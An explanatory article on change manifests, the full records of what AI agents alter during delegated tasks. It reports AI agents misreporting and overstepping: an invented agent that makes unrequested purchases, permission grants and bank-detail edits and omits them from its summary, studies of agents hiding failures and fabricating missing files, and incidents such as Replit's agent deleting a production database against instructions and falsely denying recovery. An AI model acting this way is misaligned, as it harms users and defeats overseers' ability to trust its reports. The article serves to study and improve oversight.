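# Manifests of side effects and changed state after AI agent tasks

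## What a change manifest records

A change manifest is the full list of what an AI agent changed during one task: files it wrote, records it edited, messages it sent, money it spent, and permissions it granted. It is written for the person who delegated the task, who was usually doing something else while the agent ran and now has to decide whether to accept the result and which changes to undo.

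In an invented example, a purchasing manager keeps 412 supplier records in a database and asks an agent to merge the duplicates and email the affected suppliers about new payment terms. The agent reports, "Merged 18 duplicates and notified the suppliers." It has deleted 18 duplicate records and updated 21 others. Of those updates, 18 were what the manager asked for and 3 wrongly changed bank details. The agent has also sent 19 emails, one of them to the wrong firm, created a mail-forwarding rule, bought a $49 add-on, given the add-on access to the manager's contacts, and exported the supplier list to a shared folder.

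| Class | Change in the supplier task | Total | Asked for | Not asked for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records | Duplicates deleted | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Records | Supplier records updated | 21 | 18 | 3 |
| Messages | Emails sent | 19 | 18 | 1 |
| Standing rules | Mail-forwarding rule created | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Permissions | Add-on given access to contacts | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Purchases | Add-on bought for $49 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
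| Files | Supplier list exported to a shared folder | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| All | | 62 | 54 | 8 |

The summary is accurate but leaves out all eight changes that nobody asked for. Three of those changes altered bank details, which could send the firm's next payments to the wrong accounts.

### Agents, tool calls and state

The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* describes AI agents as systems that sense their surroundings and act on them with some autonomy, using tools to reach a goal. The language model inside such a system only produces output. To act, it emits a tool call, a structured request such as "send this text to this address". OpenAI's guide for developers explains that the surrounding application then runs the code and returns the result to the model. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) calls that surrounding program the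 harness. The harness has a copy of every request, but its only information about what happened at the mail server or in the supplier database is the reply.

State is whatever the systems an agent can reach hold at a given moment, such as database rows, files in a shared folder, mail rules and access permissions. *Planarian* (2026), which describes software for managing and rolling back an agent's changes, distinguishes local state from remote state, and a manifest has to cover both. Changed state is the difference between the state before the task and the state after it. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes this from what the agent says. An agent may end its run with "Your flight has been booked", but a tester has to check the database for the reservation.

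### Side effects and collateral changes

A side effect, in the programming sense, is any change an agent makes outside its own conversation, whether or not anyone asked for it. The supplier task has 62 side effects, including the 18 deletions the manager wanted and the forwarding rule she did not want.

A collateral change is a side effect that nobody requested and the task didn't require. There are eight collateral changes. The second condition matters because requests seldom list every step. For example, nobody would object if an agent created an unrequested folder because it needed one to file a report.

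*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), a benchmark of 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, puts nearly the same idea in set notation, under the name collateral damage (CD):

CD = W ∖ (A ∪ B)

Here W is the set of writes, meaning tool calls that changed something. A is the set of writes the user authorised, B is a small set of bookkeeping writes that the benchmark also allows, and ∖ means "excluding". If each write touches one item, W has 62 members in the supplier task, A has 54 and B has none, which leaves 8. The benchmark identifies a write partly by its target and the fields it modifies, so permission to email 18 suppliers does not cover emailing a nineteenth firm.

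The formula measures only whether a change was authorised, not whether it did harm, so the $49 add-on would count as collateral even if it turned out to be worth having. The benchmark is stricter than ordinary usage when a request is ambiguous. If a user asks an agent to forward Alice's email and two of Alice's emails fit the description, any write before a clarifying question counts as a violation, even if the agent happens to forward the email the user meant.

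An agent may undo some of its changes within a single run, such as by discarding an email draft or deleting a temporary file it wrote. *Cordon* (2026), a proposal for handling agent actions as transactions, treats a side effect as committed once it becomes durable or externally visible. That is a sensible test for a manifest too. A manifest that follows it omits the discarded draft but includes a sent email, even if the agent later clears it from the sent folder, because the recipient still has it.

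Reads are harder to classify. *Task Success Is Not Enough* ignores them altogether, and *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (Lia and Dipta, 2026), whose benchmark gives agents free use of nine apps, never flags an agent for reading an app or logging in to it. Yet reading can do damage if the information is then passed on. Zhong and colleagues studied public reports of agents mishandling files and found that leaked secrets made up 17% of the incidents and demonstrated attacks whose type they could establish. A manifest covers part of this by listing the exported supplier list, which is a new file, and any message that carried data out. The fact that the agent read all 412 records belongs in the action log.

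### How a manifest differs from a summary, a log and a file diff

An agent's summary, or self-report, is its own account of what it did, usually given in its final message. It can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. It can also wrongly indicate that nothing needs checking. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026), agents gave the status "completed" to 90% of the runs in which they had duplicated an action.

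Unlike the manifest, the action log records which tool calls the agent made, in what order, and what they returned. The software around the agent writes it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, saves each message, tool use and result to a plain text file on the user's machine. Such a log gives the purchasing manager too much detail about some steps and too little about others. Searching 412 records may fill pages of the log without changing anything. If the agent then deleted all 18 duplicates with one bulk command, the log would have one line where the manifest has 18 entries.

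A tool call is only a request, so a record of the call does not show whether anything changed. Lia and Dipta test agents with a write that returns a server error, and the error does not reveal whether the write took effect. The log line is the same whether or not the database changed, and an agent that retries without checking can make the change twice. Toraman (2026), in *SCITT AI-Agent Action Receipts*, proposes a signed receipt for each action but concedes that it cannot prove the world changed to match. A change receipt, meaning a single entry in a manifest, has to establish that the change took place.

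A file diff compares two snapshots of a folder and lists the files added, removed or altered between them. For a small programming job, the diff may be nearly the whole manifest. For the supplier task, it would catch only one of the 62 changes, the exported list, and only if somebody had taken a snapshot of the shared folder beforehand. Snapshots can also miss changes to files. Anthropic warns in its documentation that Claude Code's snapshots do not track files modified by shell commands, and usually miss edits by subagents, the helper agents that a main agent starts. They also cannot cover databases or other remote systems. A snapshot of only the project folder would miss changes elsewhere, and in the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, 42% of the cases involved harm outside the project the agent was working on.

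The manifest is for someone who wants to know what is different after a task, in every system the task touched. Whoever builds it will probably draw on logs and diffs. But it has one entry per thing changed, rather than one per step as in a log, and it covers the mail account and the supplier database as well as the files that a file diff would cover.

Labels on tools cannot replace a change manifest. The Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting models to tools, lets a tool carry hints about whether it only reads, makes destructive rather than additive changes, can be safely repeated, or deals with outside parties. On the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog, the maintainers stress that these are only hints, since a server can label a tool read-only and delete files anyway. Even an accurate label describes what a tool can do, not what it changed during a particular task.

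### The classes of change

*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends that documentation separate read-only inspection, local reversible edits, external communication, financial transactions, identity-bearing actions and changes that are difficult to reverse. These categories suit decisions about what an agent may do without asking, but they overlap. An email in the manager's name fits three of them, because it is external communication, carries her identity and is difficult to reverse. In a list written after the task, it is simpler to sort entries by the kind of thing that changed and to record separately how easily each change can be reversed.

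Files are the most familiar class. The agent created one, the exported supplier list, which anyone can delete in a second. But the list was in a shared folder, so its disclosure to everyone who can open that folder matters more than the creation of a new file.

Messages include emails, chat posts, calendar invitations and anything else that reaches another person. The 19 emails are an example. Messages often accompany another change. In one task from *Task Success Is Not Enough*, a user asks only to move a review meeting with outside partners to 11am. An agent that sends the partners unsolicited notices of the new time has gone beyond the request. About half of the runs with unauthorised writes in that benchmark had an effect visible outside the user's workspace.

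Records are entries in a database or a business application, and they account for 39 of the 62 changes in the supplier task. A count leaves out more about records than about any other class of change. For example, "21 records updated" is correct, but a reader would have to open the records to find that 3 of them have the wrong bank details.

Purchases commit money, in this case $49 for the add-on. Permissions are harder to spot. When the agent gave the add-on access to the manager's contacts, it changed what the add-on could do from then on, but no contact changed and no message went out. The purchase and the permission need separate entries because a refund would not by itself withdraw the access.

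Standing rules and scheduled jobs keep running after the agent has stopped. The forwarding rule is a single entry in the manifest, but it will copy every matching email to another mailbox until someone removes it. The supplier task created no scheduled jobs, but an agent could just as easily have set one to export the supplier list every Monday, which would also repeat until someone removed it. If a manifest sorted its entries by number of changes, the 39 record changes would come first and the forwarding rule last, even though the rule most needs prompt attention.

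### Noticing, judging and undoing

The most basic use of a manifest is to let a person know that a change happened. In February 2025, the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. According to his account, reprinted in the NZ Herald, he walked away from his computer and a few minutes later got an alert from his credit card app saying he had bought some. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028* lists the charge as $31.43. Fowler noticed the purchase because of the card company's alert, which was unconnected to the agent. Changes to three bank details in a supplier database would not trigger such an alert, and the manager might first learn of them when a supplier asked about a missing payment.

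Human review does not guarantee that the person notices an agent's mistake. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy*, describes an investor who received 72 eggs that were not on his shopping list. According to the agent's explanation, which the investor posted as a screenshot, the agent had put four cartons of 18 in the cart and the investor had checked out himself.

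It is hard to measure how often changes go unnoticed. In the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether and when users noticed the harm, users noticed it immediately in 83%, only later in 10%, and never in 8%. These figures come from public reports, and people do not report what they have not noticed, so the true share of late or missed discoveries is probably higher. Security researchers reported the cases that users never noticed.

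Judging whether an agent's changes were authorised means comparing them with the request. The manifest alone is not enough, because an entry such as "email sent" doesn't show whether the recipient should have received it. The agent's level of access doesn't settle the question either. *When Agents Act Unwatched* points out that being able to edit a shared calendar doesn't give an agent permission to cancel a colleague's meeting. A finished task is also weak evidence that the agent kept to its brief. *Task Success Is Not Enough* tested 11 models from early 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and found that 12.8% of the runs that met the user's goal also contained an unauthorised write, which a check on the goal alone would have missed. That figure is partly a result of the scoring, because the benchmark counts the goal as met by default in tasks where the agent should have stopped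 to ask. Without those tasks, it falls to 4.1%. Newer models may do better.

A manifest needs the most detail when someone has to undo a change. To restore three suppliers' bank details, the manager needs to know which suppliers were affected and what their details were before, and a line reading "21 records updated" gives her neither. Some changes can't be fully undone even with a complete record. Of the cases where Zhong and colleagues could judge the prospects of recovery, 31% were easy to put right, 29% took substantial effort and 40% involved some permanent loss. Deleting the forwarding rule stops further copies but does not retrieve those already sent. The email to the wrong firm needs a compensating action, which is a new step that offsets one that can't be undone, such as a second email with a correction.

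## Why agents' final summaries leave out side effects

The purchasing manager's agent reported, "Merged 18 duplicates and notified the suppliers," and left out all eight changes that she had not asked for. These omissions could have different causes. The agent may still have had a record of the forwarding rule but treated it as too minor to mention, or it may have created the rule early on and lost all record of it by the end. It may never have received any sign that three suppliers' bank details had changed.

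How to prevent an omission depends on its cause. If the agent still had the information when it wrote its summary, a better instruction might have led it to include the side effect. Otherwise, the manager needs a record from another source, however careful the agent is.

### Compressing a long log

The most obvious cause is that a summary is much shorter than the session it describes. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared the agent's final message with the action log in 5,115 sessions from a public collection of real developers' work with coding agents, mostly Claude Code. The median session had 59 actions, and the median final message contained four claims.

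Their measure of omission is the share of logged actions that no claim in the report refers to:

Om(L, R) = 1 − |{a ∈ L : some claim in R matches a}| / |L|

L is the log, R is the report, and the vertical bars mean "the number of". A report that referred to every action would score 0, and one that referred to none would score 1. The mean was 0.906, so reports referred to, on average, about one action in eleven.

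The matching rule has a large effect on that figure. If a claim named a file or a command, a program matched it to the first log entry containing that name. A language model matched most of the other claims. Either way, each claim could match at most one action, so a session with 59 actions and four claims can't score below 1 − 4/59, or 0.932, however good the report is.

The supplier task shows how much the omission score can differ from the share of changes a reader would miss. Suppose each of the 62 changes took one tool call. The agent's sentence contains two claims, so its omission score is 1 − 2/62, or 0.968. But a reader told that the agent merged 18 duplicates and notified the suppliers will take this to cover 18 deletions, 18 updates and 18 emails. That leaves out 8 of the 62 changes, or 13%. If the agent also made 412 calls to read the records, the omission score rises to 0.996,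 although nothing more has changed.

The omission rate of 0.906 mostly reflects how short reports are, and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich accept that a report covering every action would be as long as the log. The rate hardly depended on how the session had gone, and was only about 1.6 percentage points higher where the developer later altered or removed the agent's code. Because nearly all reports are thin, a reader can't treat a thin one as a warning sign.

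Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tested how much of the log a reader could rebuild from the report alone. They had a language model read the report and list the actions it implied, using six broad types such as reading, writing and running commands. They scored the list by F1, which combines the share of listed actions that were right with the share of real actions that were listed. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and the mean was 0.202. Brevity lowers this score too. The model was told not to pad its list, and a reader who listed four of 59 actions, all correctly, would score only 0.127.

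They had also hoped to count false claims by asking a language model whether the log supported each one. To test this checker, they judged 99 claims by hand without seeing its answers. The checker accepted 67% of the claims, while they accepted 36%. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.185, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. They reported the checker's estimate that 35.3% of claims lacked support, but sensibly drew no conclusion from it. The same model helped with the matching used for the omission score. They argue that its leniency there could only have matched too many actions, so true omission would be higher than the score.

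Yang, He and colleagues (2026) give a better estimate of false claims in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. They annotated 435 reports from the same collection by hand and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. In a separate set of 339 such claims, 69% overstated what the agent had achieved. One agent reported "Done" after pushing its work to a new branch in the wrong repository, so its claim of success also hid an unwanted change. The study's automatic detector agreed well with the human annotations, which suggests that the task is possible and that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's checker was weak. But a claim checker can only assess the claims a report makes, so it would pass the supplier summary, whose two claims are both true.

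### Mentioning a change without explaining it

A report can mention an event and still leave the reader unable to act on it. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* with a benchmark called CTXGAP. They had a coding agent work on 37 real software bugs and stopped it at four points in each task: after it had investigated, written a fix, run tests and assessed the remaining risks. At each point, a language model picked out facts from the full record of the run, including tool outputs and the agent's reasoning, and turned them into questions. A model then answered them twice, once from the agent's reports so far and once from the full record.

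On 4,799 questions, the reader scored 52.0% from the reports and 92.7% from the full record. Text from the terminal window, about four times as long as the reports, brought the score to 73.6%. The agents scored 93.6% when the researchers asked them directly, so they had nearly all of the missing information available but did not report it.

The gap was still 34.8 points at the last stop in the 30 tasks where the final fix passed hidden tests, so it was not confined to tasks that went badly. Two language models separately judged which questions would matter to a supervisor, and the gap was 36.1 points among those both considered relevant. However, no human supervisor made those judgements, and one model did much of the writing, answering and grading of the questions. A separate pipeline built on DeepSeek, a different model, found a gap of 39.8 points on the same runs, so the result doesn't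 seem to be a quirk of the first model.

Two people examined 195 facts that the reader could not recover from the reports. They attributed 55% and 59% of the gap to facts that the reports mentioned in too little detail, and 42% and 34% to facts that the reports omitted. In one task, the report mentioned a test with a fake version of a database program but did not identify the two scripts the agent had written or explain what each one tested.

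Xu and colleagues then added the missing material in different forms. Merely mentioning a fact did not raise the score. Adding evidence from the run raised the score by 19 points compared with a mention alone, although the researchers could see the reference answers when they chose that evidence. A manifest entry such as "21 records updated" can fail in the same way as a mention without evidence.

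Better writing can recover some of the loss without more words. On a subset of the stops, Xu and colleagues had a model use the full record to rewrite the reports at about the same length, which raised the score from 67.2% to 75.5%. Telling the model to focus on the kinds of facts that reports most often missed made no detectable difference. Recovering much of the rest apparently takes more space. In another experiment, they kept the original reports and added text to them. An ordinary summary of about 1,600 characters raised the score only from 51.2% to 51.8%, while a targeted addition of about 5,700 characters brought it to 68.6%. Asking an agent for a second summary is therefore unlikely to help much unless the request specifies what to cover and allows room for it.

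### Effects the agent never saw

CTXGAP takes its questions from the record of the run, so it can't detect a change that the record doesn't include. Rewriting the summary wouldn't add such a change either.

Agents can easily cause these hidden changes in office software. *World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li et al., 2026) describes a test environment with 55 background workflows and more than 4,000 business rules. It is built on ServiceNow, a system that large organisations use to manage equipment, staff requests and similar records. In one example, an agent assigns a piece of equipment to an employee and receives a reply that the assignment succeeded. The employee now has more than three items, so a workflow lowers his security clearance by one level. That triggers another workflow, which takes away any equipment that requires the old clearance. The agent is not notified of either change.

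Gupta and colleagues also ran agents with an audit log that listed the table, column, old value and new value for each database change. This raised the task success rate by up to seven times. They didn't measure the quality of the agents' reports, but an agent can't report a change it has no way of finding out about.

Something similar could explain the worst part of the supplier task. Suppose the database has a rule that copies a supplier's bank details to its sister companies' records whenever someone saves the supplier's record. When the agent saves a merged record, the rule overwrites three others, but the database's reply confirms only the save. The agent could then report all the information it had and still leave out the three overwritten records.

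Files pose the same problem. Zhong and colleagues point out that an ordinary build command may run a program that reads private keys or edits settings, with nothing in the output to show it. Among the public reports of file misuse where they could establish how the agent reacted, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68%, recognised the harm and apologised in 21%, and lied in 11%. The share of agents that were unaware of the problem is probably lower than 68%, because an agent can notice a problem and carry on anyway.

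In *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments*, Yang, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured separately whether agents noticed a problem and whether they reported it. They gave 15 models a routine data task in a folder where someone had planted a file that could run unwanted code. A monitor outside the agent's control recorded that the code ran in 62 of 90 runs. In 46 of those 62, the agent remarked at some point that something about the file seemed risky or odd. Only 13 of the final reports mentioned the problem, and 3 of those 13 denied that the code had run. So in at least 33 runs the agent voiced a concern but left it out of its report, and more visibility into side effects would not have been enough to prevent the omission.

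### Steps lost from the context

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) describes how agents replace the history of a session with a shorter version when it outgrows this window, a step called compaction. The model no longer receives anything the shorter version omits. Suppose the supplier agent created its forwarding rule in the first few minutes, and compaction then kept only the list of duplicates still to be merged. The agent would write its final message with no record of the rule in its context.

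There is good evidence that compaction loses instructions. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) tested whether side constraints, the conditions users set on how a task is done, remain after compaction. In naturally occurring coding sessions, at most 28.6% of them did. In an illustration, a constraint is lost during compaction and the agent then deletes ten emails without approval. Zhong and colleagues found instructions lost from the context in 28 of their 290 reports.

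Agents often still finish their work well after compaction. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) tested two models with million-token windows and varied when compaction happened, between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text). The models' task performance did not meaningfully change. This is weaker evidence that their reports stay accurate, because an agent can complete a programming task from the files in front of it without remembering which ones it changed. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) notes that an agent may still have its plan, its instructions and the files it has written, but has to work out again which of its claims it had established.

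The direct evidence on compaction covers constraints and task success, so it is uncertain how often compaction removes a side effect from the final summary. Reports can also omit early events while the agent still has access to them. In CTXGAP, the average number of facts that a reader could not recover rose from 9.4 at the first stop to 22.3 at the fourth, and 18.9 of the 22.3 came from earlier turns. Later reports seldom restored what an early report had left out.

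### Drifting toward the plan

Agents often describe what they are about to do before they do it. If the work then takes a different course, the final report may still resemble the plan. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tested this by converting the plan P, the log L and the report R into sequences of their six action types. They compared sequences by the longest common subsequence, LCS, which is the longest series of steps that appears in the same order in both, with gaps allowed. Two formulas give the departure from the plan and the drift of the report:

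Div(P, L) = 1 − LCS(P, L) / |P|

Rep = LCS(R, P) / |R| − LCS(R, L) / |R|

Div is 0 if the agent carried out every planned step in order, and 1 if it carried out none of them. Rep, the repair index, is positive when the report resembles the plan more than it resembles the log.

Across the 2,327 sessions that had all three sequences, the median of Rep was zero and 38.7% of sessions had a positive value, so reports do not generally resemble the plan more than the work. But Rep rose with Div, which measures how far execution departed from the plan, by 0.77 as Div went from 0 to 1. In the sessions that departed furthest, reports did tend to resemble the plan more than the work.

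Part of that slope follows from the formulas. When Div is 0, the log contains the whole plan in order. Any sequence the report shares with the plan must then also appear in the log, so Rep can't be above zero. The researchers' adjustment for sequence length does not remove this effect. The formulas don't force Rep to be positive at the other end of the scale, so there probably is some drift, but 0.77 likely overstates it. The index is also very coarse, with a median of four claims per report.

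If the drift is real, it would affect collateral changes more than most others, because plans rarely include them. The supplier summary reads like a plan put into the past tense, covering only the merging and the emails. However, six broad action types are too coarse to show that a particular unplanned change was left out. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest that training may favour coherent stories, or that an agent may use its plan as an outline for its summary, but they do not infer intent.

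### Running out of turns

Some runs end before the agent writes a final summary. Developers usually limit how many turns an agent may take, and the agent can reach the limit after it has changed something. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) tested small models with a limit of 15 turns, and 17% of the damaging runs ended without a report because they reached it.

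If an agent is interrupted, its user has only the messages it sent along the way. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) tested how reliable those messages are. The study used a benchmark in which agents handle telephone customers' technical problems, and required each message to the customer to end with one of four status tags. The tags meant that the agent was still gathering information, was ready to act but had changed nothing, had changed something but not finished, or had finished. The study determined the correct tag from the state of the simulated system.

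GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 were right at least 90% of the time before they acted and at least 87% of the time after finishing, but only 6% to 12% of the time in the middle of the task. Five of the models did worst in the middle, and 82% to 90% of their wrong but properly formed tags at that stage indicated that the agent had not yet acted. This is a serious mistake for someone who needs to know what has changed. The purchasing manager could open an interrupted run, read that the agent was ready to begin, and start the job again with half the duplicates already gone.

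The newest models tend to under-report completion instead. After some formatting around its tags was removed, GPT-6 Astra was right every time mid-task but only 48% of the time after completion, when all its errors named an earlier stage. Some of these tasks ended with a transfer to a human, which an agent might reasonably not regard as finished. Under-reporting completion is safer when a person reads the tag, because they will probably check, than when software reads it and tells the agent to continue.

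Wang and colleagues also ran scripted conversations, where models more often left out the status or called another tool instead of reporting it. Including the correct stage in the prompt did not generally close the gap, so a lack of information was evidently not the only reason for the missing reports.

### Concealing a failure

An agent may also leave out a change because mentioning it would reveal that something had failed. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, gave 11 models 200 tasks with an obstacle built in, such as a broken tool or a file that did not exist. They define upward deception as any case where

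Φ(R, g) > Φ(τ, g)

Φ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, g is the user's goal, R is the final report and τ is the full course of the run. The condition holds when the report makes a failed task look successful. The definition doesn't require intent to mislead, so "deception" is too strong a word for it.

| Obstacle | Behaviour counted | Average of 11 models | Lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|
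| File-reading tool broken | Gave an answer without reporting the failure | 62.5% | 27.5–97.5% |
| File lacks the information needed | Gave an answer without reporting the gap | 76.4% | 55.0–90.0% |
| File unreadable, similar one beside it | Used the other file without disclosing it | 53.6% | 2.5–90.0% |
| No download tool | Did not report the failed download | 72.1% | 30.0–97.5% |
| File does not exist online | Did not report the failed download | 60.7% | 0.0–82.5% |

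In the two download tasks, some agents wrote the missing file themselves and passed it off as the real one. On average they did so in 22% of runs without a download tool and in 45% of runs where the file did not exist. The invented file is a side effect that the agent misdescribes in its report. A manifest would list the new file, but an entry reading "file created" would not show that the contents were made up.

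Many of the tasks required an answer in a fixed format, such as a choice from a list, which left the agent no obvious place to report that it couldn't open a file. When Guo and colleagues dropped this requirement for three of the models, the rate of unreported failures fell by 22.5 to 40 percentage points. Explicit instructions not to guess and to report problems cut the rate by 33 to 48 points, but left it between 25% and 50%.

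Guo and colleagues offer two explanations, neither of which requires an intent to deceive. First, training may give more reward to answers that look helpful and complete than to answers that admit a gap. Second, a tool failure often reaches the agent as one line of text among many, and the agent can treat it as a minor glitch.

The obstacles were deliberate, so these are not rates for ordinary work, and the models date from 2025. GPT-5, which OpenAI had trained against deception, reported every missing file in the last task but failed to report the broken reading tool in 62.5% of runs. More recent work by Wang and colleagues also suggests that circumstances affect reports. When they withdrew a tool that the agent needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system, false claims of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4%, although the task was no further along. Some of those agents may have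 meant only that their own part was over, but a user who reads "completed" would not know that.

### Why there is no rate for omitted side effects

Neither the 91% figure from the omission score nor the 48% figure from CTXGAP measures the share of side effects that agents leave unreported, so these figures don't show that agents omit most of them.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich count every search, file read and test run as an action. Of the 355,942 actions in their collection, 0.3% matched a pattern for commands that are hard to reverse, such as deleting a folder and its contents. The omission score does not separate these from other actions. CTXGAP includes questions about failed attempts, assumptions and decisions as well as changes. If agents mention edits more readily than reads, which seems likely, the omission rate for changes is lower than either study's figure. If they mention requested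 changes more readily than unrequested ones, the rate for collateral changes could be higher. The supplier summary leaves out 13% of all changes and 100% of the collateral ones.

Both studies also cover only coding agents, whose users can usually inspect the altered files. The manager has no comparable way to inspect her mail rules. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich looked for records of other kinds of work and rejected one large collection because it stored clicks and screen positions but no text from the agent. A proper estimate would need an independent record of what changed and a list of what the user had asked for. Researchers could then count how many of the unrequested changes a reader can identify from the summary.

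### Which omissions matter

A natural defence of agents is that summaries should be short. The manager asked the agent to merge duplicates and doesn't want to read about 412 database lookups. A summary that skips the lookups and covers 54 requested changes in one sentence is a good one, and a score that penalises it for its brevity measures something she doesn't need.

That defence works for anything the reader can infer. She can infer 18 deletions from "merged 18 duplicates" because she asked for the merge, but she can't infer a forwarding rule, an export or a $49 payment. The defence also doesn't explain every omission, since Xu and colleagues gained 8 points with no extra length.

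A reasonable test is whether knowing a fact would change what the reader does. The manager would correct the three bank details before the next payment run, delete the forwarding rule and withdraw the add-on's access to her contacts. A list of the records the agent had read would probably not change what she does. CTXGAP used a similar standard, giving its highest importance level to facts whose absence could change a user's instructions or judgement. In a small simulation, Xu and colleagues gave one extra fact to a model acting as a supervisor. The model changed its next instruction 19 points more often when earlier reports had not conveyed that fact than when they had. This has not been tested with human supervisors.

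Changes that can still be undone deserve more attention in a summary than they seem to get. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested agents with a tool that truncated its output, so they could act without seeing every record that matched the request. When the action was reversible, 11 of the 12 agents that went ahead told the user in at most half of the runs in which they acted. Even a change that takes seconds to reverse, such as a new forwarding rule, belongs in the summary, because the user can't undo it without knowing that it exists.

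## Incidents in which agents misreported what they had changed

The supplier summary was incomplete, but both of its claims were true. In several incidents from 2025 and 2026, agents made false statements to their users about what they had changed or about the state of a system.

This section sorts the misreports into four kinds. In a false belief about state, the agent's report matches the information it was working from but not the actual state of the system. In an unsupported claim of success, the agent reports work or a check that it did not do. In a false claim about recovery, the agent misstates whether damage can be undone, or who undid it. In concealment, the agent had the correct information and produced something that hid it. "Belief" is shorthand for what the agent treated as true in its messages and later actions. There is often little evidence of what information an agent had,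 so some cases could belong to two kinds.

### False beliefs about state

In July 2025, Anuraag Gupta, a product manager who did not consider himself a developer (Slashdot, *Google Gemini Deletes User's Files*), was trying out Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent. WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) summarises his published post-mortem. He asked the agent to rename a folder and move its contents into a new subfolder. The agent replied that it couldn't rename its working folder and proposed creating a new folder for the files instead. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked.

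According to Gupta's analysis, the Windows move command renames a file if the destination folder does not exist. Each file therefore took the same new name and overwrote the previous one, until only the last file remained. The agent treated the moves as successful. Gupta noticed the problem when he couldn't find the new folder. The agent reported that the files were lost only after he asked it to reverse the moves and the attempt failed.

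In its final message, which appears in a copy of the Hacker News discussion on frontpage, the agent wrote that the command to create the folder had "likely failed silently" and that the files had gone "to an unknown location". If Gupta's analysis is right, this account was also wrong, because the agent had overwritten the files. A user who believed it might have spent hours searching the disk for them.

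Nearly all of this comes from Gupta's own account. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* links to what he presented as a full record of the session, but ITPro's *The Replit vibe coding incident* reports that he has since deleted his GitHub post.

In the laboratory study *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), 20 researchers spent two weeks trying to break agents that had email accounts, chat access and their own virtual machines. One researcher asked an agent called Ash to delete an email containing a secret, a fictional password. Ash had no tool for deleting email. It reset the email setup on its own machine, with her approval but not its owner's, and claimed that the secret was gone. The owner then opened the mailbox on the provider's website and found the email still there. The reset had changed only local state, and it mainly cut Ash off from its mail until the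 owner reinstalled it.

Ash later made a subtler error by overstating what it had deleted. It had published a document that named six researchers, and one of them demanded that it delete their names from its memory. Ash removed the names from its memory files and said that "the record is gone", but the names were still in the text of the current conversation. Another researcher noticed the contradiction because Ash had acknowledged in a private chat that it knew the person who had complained.

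### Claims of success without support

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (9 July 2026) includes short summaries written by an automated monitor that checks how the company's staff use the model. In one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the family, edited an internal research draft to say that an equation had been computed and verified. When challenged, the model found that the script had assigned the expected answer. The integral that was supposed to produce that answer had never done so. The summary doesn't include the original request or the reason for the challenge.

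The monitor also concluded that the model knew it had not done the check. If so, this case comes close to concealment. OpenAI's monitor reads the model's written reasoning, which is better evidence of what information the model had than the draft alone. But its conclusion is automated, and readers can't check it against the transcript.

In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher asked the agent Ash to write the time of its last check into a file and then watch the file for changes. Ash started two background scripts with no stopping condition and announced "Setup Complete!" The short request had left two processes running indefinitely on the owner's server. When the researcher asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash listed wasted resources and the difficulty of stopping the scripts later, but it did not stop the two it had already started. This is a weaker case than the equation because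 Ash's announcement was accurate about the setup and misled only by suggesting that the work had ended.

A researcher asked another agent in the study, Jarvis, for all the emails received in a 12-hour period, and it returned six. When asked to cross-check, it returned 18. Jarvis was listing emails rather than its own changes, but the same error would be serious in a change manifest. If the purchasing manager asked her agent to list everything it had changed, she might get a third of the entries and no sign that the rest were missing.

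### False claims about recovery

The best-known case involves Replit, a service that lets people build software by describing it to an agent. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data* (2025) draws on public posts by Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs. In July 2025, Lemkin was building an application with the agent and had told it not to change any code without permission. The agent deleted the application's live production database, which Fortune reports held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

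When Lemkin questioned the agent, it admitted running commands without authorisation. But it also told him that Replit's rollback feature did not cover databases and that the agent had destroyed every version of his database. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked.

The Stack points out that Replit's documentation already described rollback as reversing database changes, and suggests that Lemkin should have read it. That is a little harsh, because the same passage describes rollback as affecting the "development environment", and Lemkin had lost a production database. Replit began automatically separating development and production databases only after the incident. The documentation was still a better source on rollback than the agent, though trying the rollback was better than relying on either.

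The agent likely made this false claim because it had no reliable information about the rollback system and produced a plausible answer. An attempt to appear successful is a weaker explanation, because the claim made the agent's mistake look worse than it was. Lemkin told Fortune that, in hindsight, he would have challenged the agent's account. A user who accepted it might have given up on data that was still recoverable.

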